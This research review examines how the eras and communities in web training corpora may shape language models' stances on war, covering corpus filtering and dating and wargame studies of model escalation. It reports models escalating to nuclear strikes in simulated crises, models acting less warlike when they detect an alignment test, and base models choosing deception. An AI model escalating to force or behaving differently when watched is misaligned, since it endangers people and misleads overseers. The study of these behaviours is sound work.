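# How the periods and communities in web training data affect what language models say about war and geopolitics

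## What the question is and how training text could affect a model's views

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, called a corpus, made up mostly of web pages. These pages were written in different years and by different groups of people, who have written about war in different ways. An editorial from 1914, a Cold War strategy paper and a forum thread about Ukraine may all be in the same corpus. The question is whether that mixture makes the trained model more or less likely to favour force, threats or one side in a conflict. A model's "views" here are regularities in its output, whether or not it believes anything.

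The question has some practical importance because defence and national-security organisations have begun to use language models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have promised that people will make any decision to use them, but that a model may still shape the assessments and options those people see.

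### From web page to model

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small American nonprofit has collected since 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) stresses that the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. The crawler, the program that fetches the pages, prioritizes sites that many other pages link to. English is the dominant language, and some sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block most or all of the crawling. The archive therefore represents some communities more heavily than others even before developers filter it.

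Developers then throw away most of the crawled text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute has published its whole training process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, the last from the end of 2024. Filters removed spam, adult sites, repetitive text, pages of extreme length and everything that was not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicate text (deduplication) cut these to 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted the rest into 24 topics, including politics, and 20 grades of quality.

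The team next decided how often to sample from each pile. This step, called reweighting, changes the proportions of a corpus but not the text in it. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures and picked the mixture predicted to score best on test tasks. The result had a far larger share of science and software than the web does, and the best-graded pages could appear up to seven times. The quality classifier's standard for good text came partly from chatbot conversations, so it might well give a 1914 editorial a low grade. None of these steps sorts pages by the year they were written, so the era mix, meaning the share of a corpus's text that comes from each period, is a side effect of other choices.

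Next comes pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. The text passes through the model in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion of them; *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model whose developers cleaned Common Crawl in much the same way, gives a figure of 20.7 trillion. At every token the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the average penalty, or loss:

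$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave that token based on all the tokens before it.

Suppose the words "The right answer to the blockade is" occur a hundred times in the corpus, 70 times before "force" and 30 times before "talks". If the model gives "force" probability $p$ and "talks" the rest, its average loss at that point is $-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.76 when $p$ is 0.9. Its minimum, 0.61, is at $p = 0.7$, whether or not force was the right answer to the blockade. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves that, in general, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the text itself. Similarly, a lemma in *LLM Biases* (2026)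 states that the best prediction for a context is the observed frequency of whatever followed it.

Real models only approximate this optimum, and long passages rarely repeat word for word, so a model has to generalise from similar contexts. Those contexts also carry clues about who was writing and when. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a continuation and $e$ for the period a text comes from. Then

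$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e)$$

If older writers recommend force 80% of the time and recent writers 40%, and older writers supply a quarter of the text resembling the prompt, the predicted rate is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 50%. If the older share rises to a half, the rate becomes 60%. This ten-point shift is the change in share (0.25) multiplied by the gap between the periods (0.4), so it is zero if either is zero. The shift also shrinks if the prompt indicates its date, because the model can then draw on text from that period and the overall mix hardly matters. The chat format may itself indicate a recent date.

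Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets and does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained Olmo 3 first on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, the writers in the corpus supply the material for the Assistant.

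### Three dates for one page

A web page from 2020 might reprint a speech from 1962 and comment on it. The publication date is when someone wrote a text or first released it, so this page has two, 1962 for the speech and 2020 for the commentary. The crawl date is when a crawler copied the page, perhaps in 2021 and again in 2024. The period the page describes includes 1962, and also 1938 if the speaker mentioned the Munich agreement.

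The archive records the crawl date, so researchers can easily get it, but it is the least informative of the three dates. Deduplication makes it even less informative. When Ettinger and colleagues found near-identical documents, they kept the most recently crawled copy, so the page from 2020 would be kept with a crawl date of 2024. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier open corpus, reports that removing repeated web addresses alone eliminated 53.2% of documents, and that a further step removed identical pages at different addresses, such as one news article in several online newspapers.

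Olmo 3's deduplication also deleted passages from inside documents. When a passage of 500 bytes or more (a short paragraph) occurred repeatedly, it deleted repeats but kept at least one occurrence. If fifty websites quote a famous speech from 1962, this step could delete the speech from some of them and leave only the commentary from 2020.

The speech and the commentary may influence a model's views differently, because the commentator knows how the crisis ended and the speaker did not. Assigning the whole page to either 1962 or 2020 therefore misdates part of it. Similarly, a corpus could contain almost no text from before 1990 and still contain a great deal about the Second World War. Researchers who measure the publication dates of real corpora need to specify which date they mean.

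### Hawks, doves and dispositions

The words "hawk" and "dove" come from foreign policy debates. According to the scholarship summarized in *Of Six Minds on the Matter* (Brown, 2017), hawks take adversarial positions and want to deter opponents with clear signals of resolve and military strength, while doves advocate accommodation and conciliation. Once a war has begun, hawks tend to oppose negotiation and doves accept a settlement with concessions. In the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld were hawks and Colin Powell was a dove. Several scholars treat the labels as two ends of a continuum with many people in between, which is also the sensible way to apply them to a model.

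Brown complains that such labels describe positions without explaining them. The same problem applies to language models, because calling a model hawkish when it picks air strikes doesn't show whether the cause is the training text, post-training or the wording of the question. Hawkishness is also different from taking sides, since a model could blame the same country in every dispute and still recommend talks every time.

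The stance of a text or model is the measured direction and strength of its support for a position. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) score a collection of documents as $(S-O)/(S+O)$, where $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, so 60 in favour and 40 against gives 0.2. For models, they average answers on a scale from −1 to 1, where a score near zero means that the model does not consistently take either side. They give each model 72 versions of every statement, 30 times each, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

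A single answer is very weak evidence of a disposition, a tendency that holds across many wordings and scenarios. Jensen and colleagues similarly attribute a pattern to the model only if it persists when someone repeats the question or reorders the options. They put each of their nuclear-policy questions to eight leading models five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts about escalation. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) found that a cue that the model was undergoing an alignment test lowered average willingness to start a war by 13.43 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a decrease in all 20 models. A model that seems dovish in a test may therefore seem less so in use.

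A model's knowledge of what hawks argue is different from a tendency to argue it. Marks and colleagues note that a model that continues Barack Obama's speeches well must have some internal model of Obama. By the same logic, a good base model can convincingly continue a hawk's column or a pacifist's sermon, which takes knowledge that a military historian would want it to have. A tendency shows when the model takes a side that the prompt didn't assign.

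Text about other people can still change what a model itself tends to do, as two experiments unrelated to war have shown. Marks and colleagues discuss one in which training a model to use archaic bird names also led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as though the Assistant were living in the nineteenth century. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that further training on stories about human characters could pass those characters' traits to the Assistant, although the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like.

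### Four links

For the era of the training text to affect a model's views on war, four things must all be true:

1. Some periods supply a disproportionate share of the corpus.
2. Writers in those periods treated war differently from writers in other periods.
3. Pretraining carries that difference into the base model.
4. The difference survives post-training and shows when people use the model.

The same chain applies to communities of writers as to periods. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it for the war in Ukraine, where rival accounts spread through text in many languages, enter the training data and may resurface in models' answers. The models it tested assessed the war differently depending on the language of the question. Their answers leaned further towards Russia in the official languages of countries whose publics view Russia more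 favourably. This pattern is consistent with the proposed chain but does not prove it.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Audits that sample a corpus and date its documents can establish how much of it comes from each period. Corpus linguistics, the statistical study of large text collections, can compare how writings from different periods treat war, though *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that the written record is a biased sample of the past. For example, hawkish newspapers from 1914 would not show that the public was hawkish then. This bias is less of a problem for studying a model's training than for studying history, because the model is trained only on the record.

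It is harder to show that views in the training text enter the base model. One approach is to compare stances in the data with stances in the model. Ceron and colleagues did this and found an average correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues, but they say this is an association, not a cause, and the issue closest to war was "open foreign policy". Another approach is to train period-limited models, which use only text from before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918. A modern model playing a diplomat of 1913 has to suppress what it learned about 1914, which a model trained only on earlier text never learned. But period-limited models also differ from modern ones in vocabulary, knowledge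 and usually size, so a warlike answer could have several causes.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with this idea comes from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on disputes between two countries. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, and country preferences mostly appeared in post-training. If the same were true of hawkishness, the mix of eras in the training data would matter little. But the test measures which country's conduct a model rates as more justified, not whether it favors using force. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss leanings in base models.

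Evidence on whether the influence of training text lasts into the finished model comes from following one model through its training stages and from simulated crises such as those in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). A simulation shows how the finished model behaves but gives little evidence of why, and researchers disagree about the reasons. Even models in the same simulation can have different training histories. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 wargame with five models, one of which had not been trained on human ratings.

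No study found so far tests the whole chain. The closest is on another subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs, about 1% of the data, reduced how often the base model chose misbehaviour such as deception, from 45% of the time to 9%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were still 34% without the added documents and 9% with them. So a small share of pretraining text can have an effect that persists through post-training, at least when the text describes the kind of character the model will later play. Old editorials about war do not describe AI assistants, so their effect could be much weaker.

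An equivalent experiment on war would need corpora that match in size, topic and genre and differ only in when people wrote them. The models trained on them would then need the same post-training and a large set of conflict questions. Matching the corpora would be hard because older text brings old spelling, scanning errors and authors who had never heard of nuclear weapons. Removing these differences may also remove much of what distinguishes the period.

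## How models behave in simulated crises

Most of the concern about hawkish language models comes from wargames, simulated conflicts in which players make decisions under set rules. Governments have long run wargames with human players, and since 2024 several researchers have run them with language models instead. The results range from nuclear use in almost every game to hardly any escalation, and an explanation based on training text has to account for both.

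### The 2024 wargame and a way to calm it

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game that later researchers have reused and debated. A single model played eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. The nations were named after colours and had histories loosely based on real countries. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, from trade agreements to a nuclear strike, and a separate model summarised the consequences. The game could start from a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, all of which are now several generations old.

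The team measured escalation, a rise in the intensity of a conflict, by scoring every action from −2 for steps such as disarming or opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, most of them even from the neutral starting scenario, in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. The nations tended to enter arms races, but nuclear strikes were rare.

GPT-4-Base, the only base model in the group, escalated the most. Some of its moves may have been poor continuations of a long prompt rather than hawkish choices, so the result does not establish that pretraining text is warlike or that post-training makes models less aggressive. Rivera and colleagues expected this problem and reported the model's results separately.

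A year later, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter looked for easy ways to reduce escalation in the same game. They replayed the neutral opening with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model they picked because its developers had done little to make it cautious. With no changes, the nations it played averaged 6.37 points. They then varied the temperature and the prompt, which any user can change, and ran ten games for each setting.

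Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. If the model gives option $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ it picks that option with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Lowering a model's temperature makes it choose its most likely option more often. If a model gives "force" a probability of 0.7 and "talks" 0.3, it picks "force" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% of the time at 0.5, and always near zero. In Elbaum and Panter's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score to 3.96, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score to 3.33, a total drop of 48%. This suggests that the peaceful moves were the likelier ones, and that much of the escalation came from the model occasionally sampling less likely moves.

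The changes added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Adding a summary of research on how escalation happens lowered the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write private notes on balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others lowered it by 28%. Asking for notes on de-escalation strategies lowered it by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. The model evidently had some ability to de-escalate but didn't use it much until prompted.

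Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are weak support for that conclusion. They also acknowledged that they did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their aims.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most alarming numbers come from *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash played national leaders in a nuclear crisis. Their developers have all since released newer models. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

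Payne based the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and far more warheads, while State Beta had a bigger army and a leader inclined to take risks. The games used seven scenarios, including a race for rare minerals, a test of alliances, a standoff over a strategic territory and fear of a first strike.

Every turn had three stages:

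1. **Reflect.** The model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge both.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next move and said how confident it was.
3. **Act.** It announced a move publicly and chose one privately, and the two did not have to match.

Both sides moved at once, so each had to guess what the other would do. They chose from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne took the idea from Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Each rung on Payne's ladder had a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the program sometimes raised a nuclear-level move by one to three rungs, and only the side whose move was raised knew it was an accident.

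In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached 450, the rung for a limited nuclear strike. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. In 76% of the games, at least one side reached 850, a threat to destroy cities. A player reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one case, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung but an accident escalated its move to all-out war.

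Concessions were even rarer than all-out war. The ladder offered eight, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. When the models de-escalated, they did so by using less force.

GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear-strike rung in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Its record against the other two models also improved with a deadline, from no wins in four games to six wins in eight. On the last turn of the contest over minerals, it wrote, "The alternative is certain strategic defeat", shortly before using a nuclear weapon and winning. Claude usually escalated to threatening cities and stopped there, with or without a deadline.

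The 95% figure needs some care, because it counts games, not decisions. An average game had almost 16 turns and two players, or about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent probability $q$ of being nuclear, the chance of at least one in a game would be

$$1-(1-q)^{31}$$

which is 95% when $q$ is about 9%, and still 47% when $q$ is only 2%. Real turns are not independent, since one strike tends to provoke another, but the arithmetic shows how nuclear use can occur in nearly every game without being a model's usual move. The figure may also be slightly too high. It covers everything from rung 450 upwards, and two of the higher rungs are threats rather than strikes.

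The game also rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side with the more forceful move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A model that made a concession would therefore have lost points. A threat against cities counted in full only once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. In one, allies would defect if the leader looked weak. In another, the side holding more ground on turn 15 got all the minerals. The first-strike scenario included the statement that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction".

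Payne anticipated part of this criticism. He argues that if the Cold War setting had dictated the moves, the models should have behaved alike, yet they were given the same profiles and scenarios and played in three very different styles. This is a fair point about the differences between the models, but the rules could still have pushed all three towards escalation.

### Calmer results

A few months earlier, Payne had run an experiment with almost the opposite result. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether models take more risks when losing than when winning, as people often do. Payne wrote short scenarios with three options that were worth the same on average: a certain gain of half a point, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. In the military and trade scenarios, the options were to negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. He tested Claude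 Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning), GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The models escalated once in 720 valid decisions in English, and 12 times in 245 decisions in a French version of one scenario. In a sports scenario with the same odds, they chose the all-out attack 86% of the time when their team was behind, so the rarity of escalation was not simply due to avoiding long odds. Although they rarely escalated, the models often matched the opponent's moves. In the maritime crisis and the border dispute, they did so about 75% of the time when the text emphasised losses, and 45% and 32% of the time, respectively, when it emphasised gains.

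Unlike in the nuclear game, escalation had no advantage here. All three options had the same expected value, and there was no second turn in which an opponent could exploit restraint.

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, found a similar contrast by accident. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they describe setting up a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long and bitter border dispute. The players decided their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They held some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. This surprised League and Dawson, who had read the earlier studies, so they gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes. The players again found a way out of the crisis, this time without a nuclear demonstration.

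Then they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. They ran each version only a few times and don't name the model, so this is closer to an anecdote than an experiment, as they more or less acknowledge. It is still informative, because the better weapons alone had not led to a nuclear war.

### What models recommend when asked directly

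Games are slow to run, and their results depend on earlier turns. Other researchers have instead asked models many separate questions, which makes it easier to see what changes the answers.

For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had experts write 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They swapped countries into these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less force when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain.

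The nuclear benchmark that Jensen and colleagues released in 2026 has 76 scenarios about escalation. In each one, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

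How often the models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on the country they were advising. The average was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, increasing the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Part of the nuclear rate is noise, since for 24% of the prompts the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers across its five runs.

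In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested how individual facts in a prompt affect a model's decision to invade. GPT-4o-mini played a leader deciding whether to invade and answered on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). The five scenarios resemble recent or feared wars, such as the invasions of Iraq and Ukraine and a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Each scenario included seven facts with two possible values, such as 65% or 25% domestic support for the war. This gave 128 (2⁷) combinations per scenario and 640 prompts in all, and the model answered each prompt 100 times.

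The average answer was 34.9, but this average hides an enormous range. The most favourable combination of facts averaged 84 and the least favourable 10. These were the average effects of each fact:

| Fact in the scenario | Change in score |
|---|---|
| High domestic support | +25.6 |
| High chance of quick victory | +22.9 |
| Universal international condemnation | −8.9 |
| Heavy losses among the invading troops | −7.6 |
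| Severe economic shock | −6.5 |
| Heavy civilian deaths | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity about to close | +1.1 |

So this model's answers favored war far more when the war was popular and likely to be won, and civilian deaths affected them less than any other negative consequence. Chupilkin then gave one scenario, based on Ukraine, to four more models. Their averages ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

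### The training text or the game?

Two pairs of researchers have offered competing explanations for escalation in these games. Panda and Reddie (2026), who run wargames with human players at the Carnegie Endowment and Berkeley respectively, attribute it to the training text in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. They point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are about threats, commitment and resolve. These are the subjects of deterrence theory, the study of how to stop an opponent from acting by threatening consequences. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to live with a defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. A model trained on this literature would have many more examples of reasoning towards escalation than away from it.

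They add that public doctrine is misleading. Deterrence works only if opponents believe the threats, so governments have an incentive to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are. Officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts don't reach web training data. A model trained on public statements would therefore learn to overstate what governments are prepared to do.

League and Dawson suspect instead that models escalate when the game gives them an objective that calls for it, and that an experiment like Payne's measures the rules more than the model. They acknowledge that they did too few runs to settle the question. Their game left the goals open and allowed freely written moves, while Payne's did neither, and they don't know which difference explains the different results.

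The existing results allow a rough test, because several models appear in more than one study:

| Model | Calmer result | More forceful result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | In one-off choices of equal expected value, it and the other models escalated once in 720 decisions | Reached the nuclear-strike rung in 86% of its crisis games |
| GPT-5.2 | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of its multiple-choice answers | Reached the nuclear-strike rung in all eight games with a deadline |
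| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Among the least escalatory of seven models on foreign-policy questions | The most willing of five models to order an invasion |

Judging by the names, each row appears to describe one model, so its training text is the same in both columns. The text alone therefore can't explain the contrast, and something about the task must contribute. Some of the gap arises because one study counted games and another counted single answers. Still, the contrast is good evidence for League and Dawson's side. The shift in GPT-5.2 between games with and without deadlines adds to it, although the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories. Chupilkin's experiment is stronger evidence of the same kind, because he changed one fact at a time and the score moved by up to 26 points.

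What the game cannot explain is why models differ when they face the same task. GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE on identical prompts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from the same company and averaged 2.1 and 32.7 on the same invasion scenario. These differences must come from the models, but that need not mean the training text. Post-training is an equally good candidate. Payne suggests that human raters reward harmless-sounding answers, and that this gave GPT-5.2 a reluctance to escalate that only a looming defeat could overcome. He adds that nobody outside the company can prove it. (Panda and Reddie describe this hypothesis the other way round, as though training on human ratings produced escalation.)

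Some results do fit Panda and Reddie's account. The models in the nuclear benchmark threatened far more often than they struck, as one would expect from public sources that contain many nuclear threats but no nuclear attacks since 1945. In a sample of answers written for China, a quarter mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so published doctrine does appear in the models' reasoning. The differences between countries may have a similar origin. American and British forces have often intervened abroad, and North Korea often makes nuclear threats, so a model trained on text about both may recommend that each country do roughly what it is known for. Jensen and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the differences may come from training data or from post-training, that some may be strategically appropriate, and that their design cannot identify the cause.

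League and Dawson report the clearest case of a model following its training text instead of the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what was happening in the simulated world. They call this reciting rather than reasoning. The historical record seems to be the only plausible source of the invasion.

The models' refusal to make concessions is harder to interpret. Panda and Reddie would expect it from models trained on a literature that favors victory over defeat, but in Payne's game models also lost points for conceding. Elsewhere the models seemed able to hold back. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation in 58% of its answers about nuclear crises, League and Dawson's players twice found a way out of the crisis, and one extra instruction more than halved the small Mistral model's score. Even if de-escalation is scarce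 in the training text, models still learn it.

The two explanations are also compatible. A model draws most heavily on text that resembles its prompt, and the prompts in Payne's game mention flexible response, massive retaliation and declining hegemons. The most similar text is probably Cold War strategy, with the emphasis on resolve that Panda and Reddie describe. Telling Red to settle a dispute on its own terms might have a similar effect, by making text about coercion more relevant than text about compromise. Payne accepts that a recognisable historical setting lets models draw on what they know. If so, the wording of the game affects which part of the corpus a model draws on, and the content of that part shapes its response, though nobody has tested this.

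### Why these studies cannot settle it

These researchers changed the rules, the country, the facts, the prompt or the temperature, or they compared finished models that differ in size, training text and post-training all at once. None of them changed a model's training text. Most of these models' developers don't publish their training data, so outside researchers can't check whether the more hawkish models were trained on more deterrence theory.

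League and Dawson propose an experiment that would answer part of the question. It would run one fixed version of one model through one scenario, varying whether the players set their own goals or receive them, and whether they write their moves or choose from a list. They estimate that it would take only a few hundred runs. If the escalation disappeared whenever the players set their own goals, that would be strong evidence that the game's design was causing it. But because the experiment would use only one model, with one training history, even a perfect result wouldn't show how much that history contributed.

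It is also unclear how much escalation would be too much. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, and there has been no nuclear war between states to compare the models with. A nuclear threat in 15% of answers might be hawkish, or it might roughly match how often a panel of strategists would recommend one. Comparing models with each other avoids this problem, but only shows which are more hawkish.

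Panda and Reddie didn't measure any corpus. They argue from their knowledge of the field and call their explanation only plausible. Books on nuclear strategy may be a tiny part of a web corpus, which also contains news reports, sermons, memoirs and arguments between strangers. Their explanation is also partly about period, though they don't present it that way. Schelling's best-known books date from 1960 and 1966, and Kahn's book on escalation from 1965. Payne wonders in passing whether the models' ease with tactical nuclear weapons reflects Cold War writing that treated such weapons as usable. Only dating the text in web corpora would show whether that writing is common enough to have such an effect.

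## Which years and communities web corpora contain

Measuring how much Cold War writing a web corpus contains requires dating its documents, but most web pages have no reliable date. Researchers use several substitutes for dates, but all of them have trouble with text older than the web, and most make it look far newer than it is.

### How researchers date a page

Many news sites include hidden labels in their pages that give the dates an article was published and last changed. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a testbed for AI forecasting agents, uses these labels to date about 18.8 million news articles, with the crawl date as a fallback. The dates need to be accurate because an article dated too early would show an agent the events it is supposed to predict. But a label gives the date of the page, which may not be the date of the text. If a newspaper put its 1962 editorials online in 2015, its software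 could easily label them all 2015.

Web servers can also send a "Last-Modified" date with a page. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found one in only about 17% of successful responses, both in 2019 and in 2023. Most of these dates don't help establish when a page was written. In a sample from two days in September 2023, 53% matched the crawl time exactly and 70% fell within three seconds of it. Many servers evidently generate pages on request and stamp them with the current time.

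Some web addresses contain a date, such as /2014/03/. This is good evidence of when a news story or blog post was published, but most other pages have no date in their address, and a site that moves its old articles to new software may change every address.

Another substitute is the date on which the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that has saved copies of web pages since 1996, first saved a page from a given address. The page must have existed by then, though it may have existed for months or years before. The text can also be newer than the address. For example, a newspaper's front page might have first appeared in 1998 but contain today's headlines. This method also cannot give any text a date before 1996.

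A crawl date sets only the latest possible date for a text, which may be older. *TiC-LM* (2025) divides 2.9 trillion English tokens among 114 Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) takes about 100 billion tokens from each crawl year between 2013 and 2024. *DatedGPT* aims to stop models from learning about later events, and crawl dates are enough for that.

Researchers can also count the years that a text mentions. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to the end of 2023. Such counts measure which years people write about, which can differ from when they wrote. *Analysing Timelines of National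 Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (2017) examined articles on national history in 30 language editions. The dates in them skew towards recent decades, with extra peaks at the Napoleonic Wars and the two World Wars. Apart from quotations and borrowed text, the articles were all written in 2001 or later, because Wikipedia began that year.

### One month of crawling, many years of pages

The best-known attempt to date a whole training corpus is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). It examined C4, a collection of 365 million English documents and 156 billion tokens that Google researchers filtered from the April 2019 Common Crawl release. The paper dated pages by looking up a million randomly chosen addresses in the Internet Archive. By this measure, 92% of the pages were from 2011 to 2019, and a noticeable share of the rest were between 10 and 20 years old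 at the time of the crawl.

A single month of crawling collected pages from well over a decade, which is the clearest evidence that crawl dates are a poor guide to the age of pages. The 92% figure covers only the roughly 65% of C4's addresses that the Internet Archive had saved, so it dates only about 60% of the corpus (0.65 × 0.92) to those years. Nobody knows the age of the other 35% or so.

The audit also can't identify text written before the web. Google's patent collection supplied more of C4's text than any other website, and some of its older patents were paper documents that were scanned and then machine-translated into English. The Internet Archive would date such a patent to the year its page went online, as it would a Cold War pamphlet or a Churchill speech. The audit therefore shows that most of the dated pages in C4 were recent, but not whether 1% or 10% of the words were written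 before 1990.

Another way to look for old text is to test a model trained on the corpus. Cheng, Marone and colleagues did this in *Dated Data* (2024), using versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different dates. If a model predicts the 2019 versions better than earlier or later ones, most of what it read on those subjects probably dates from around 2019. Van Adrichem and colleagues list the results for eight models and repeated the test on five newer ones. These are some of the 13:

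| Model | Training data ends | Wikipedia version predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 |

The average gap was 2.71 years. Old material in new crawls, a problem *Dated Data* had identified, would produce gaps like these. Many websites host outdated copies of Wikipedia articles, and a 2023 crawl collects those along with the current ones.

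The same models look much more current on a different test. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave them fragments such as "In 2019 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). The year at which the past tense was no longer more likely fell, on average, within about ten months of the end of the training data. For OLMo 2 7B it was 2024, more than five years later than the Wikipedia test suggests. How current a model appears evidently depends on the test. Its use of tense may be up to date while its encyclopedia text is old, and its text about war could reflect an earlier or later period than either.

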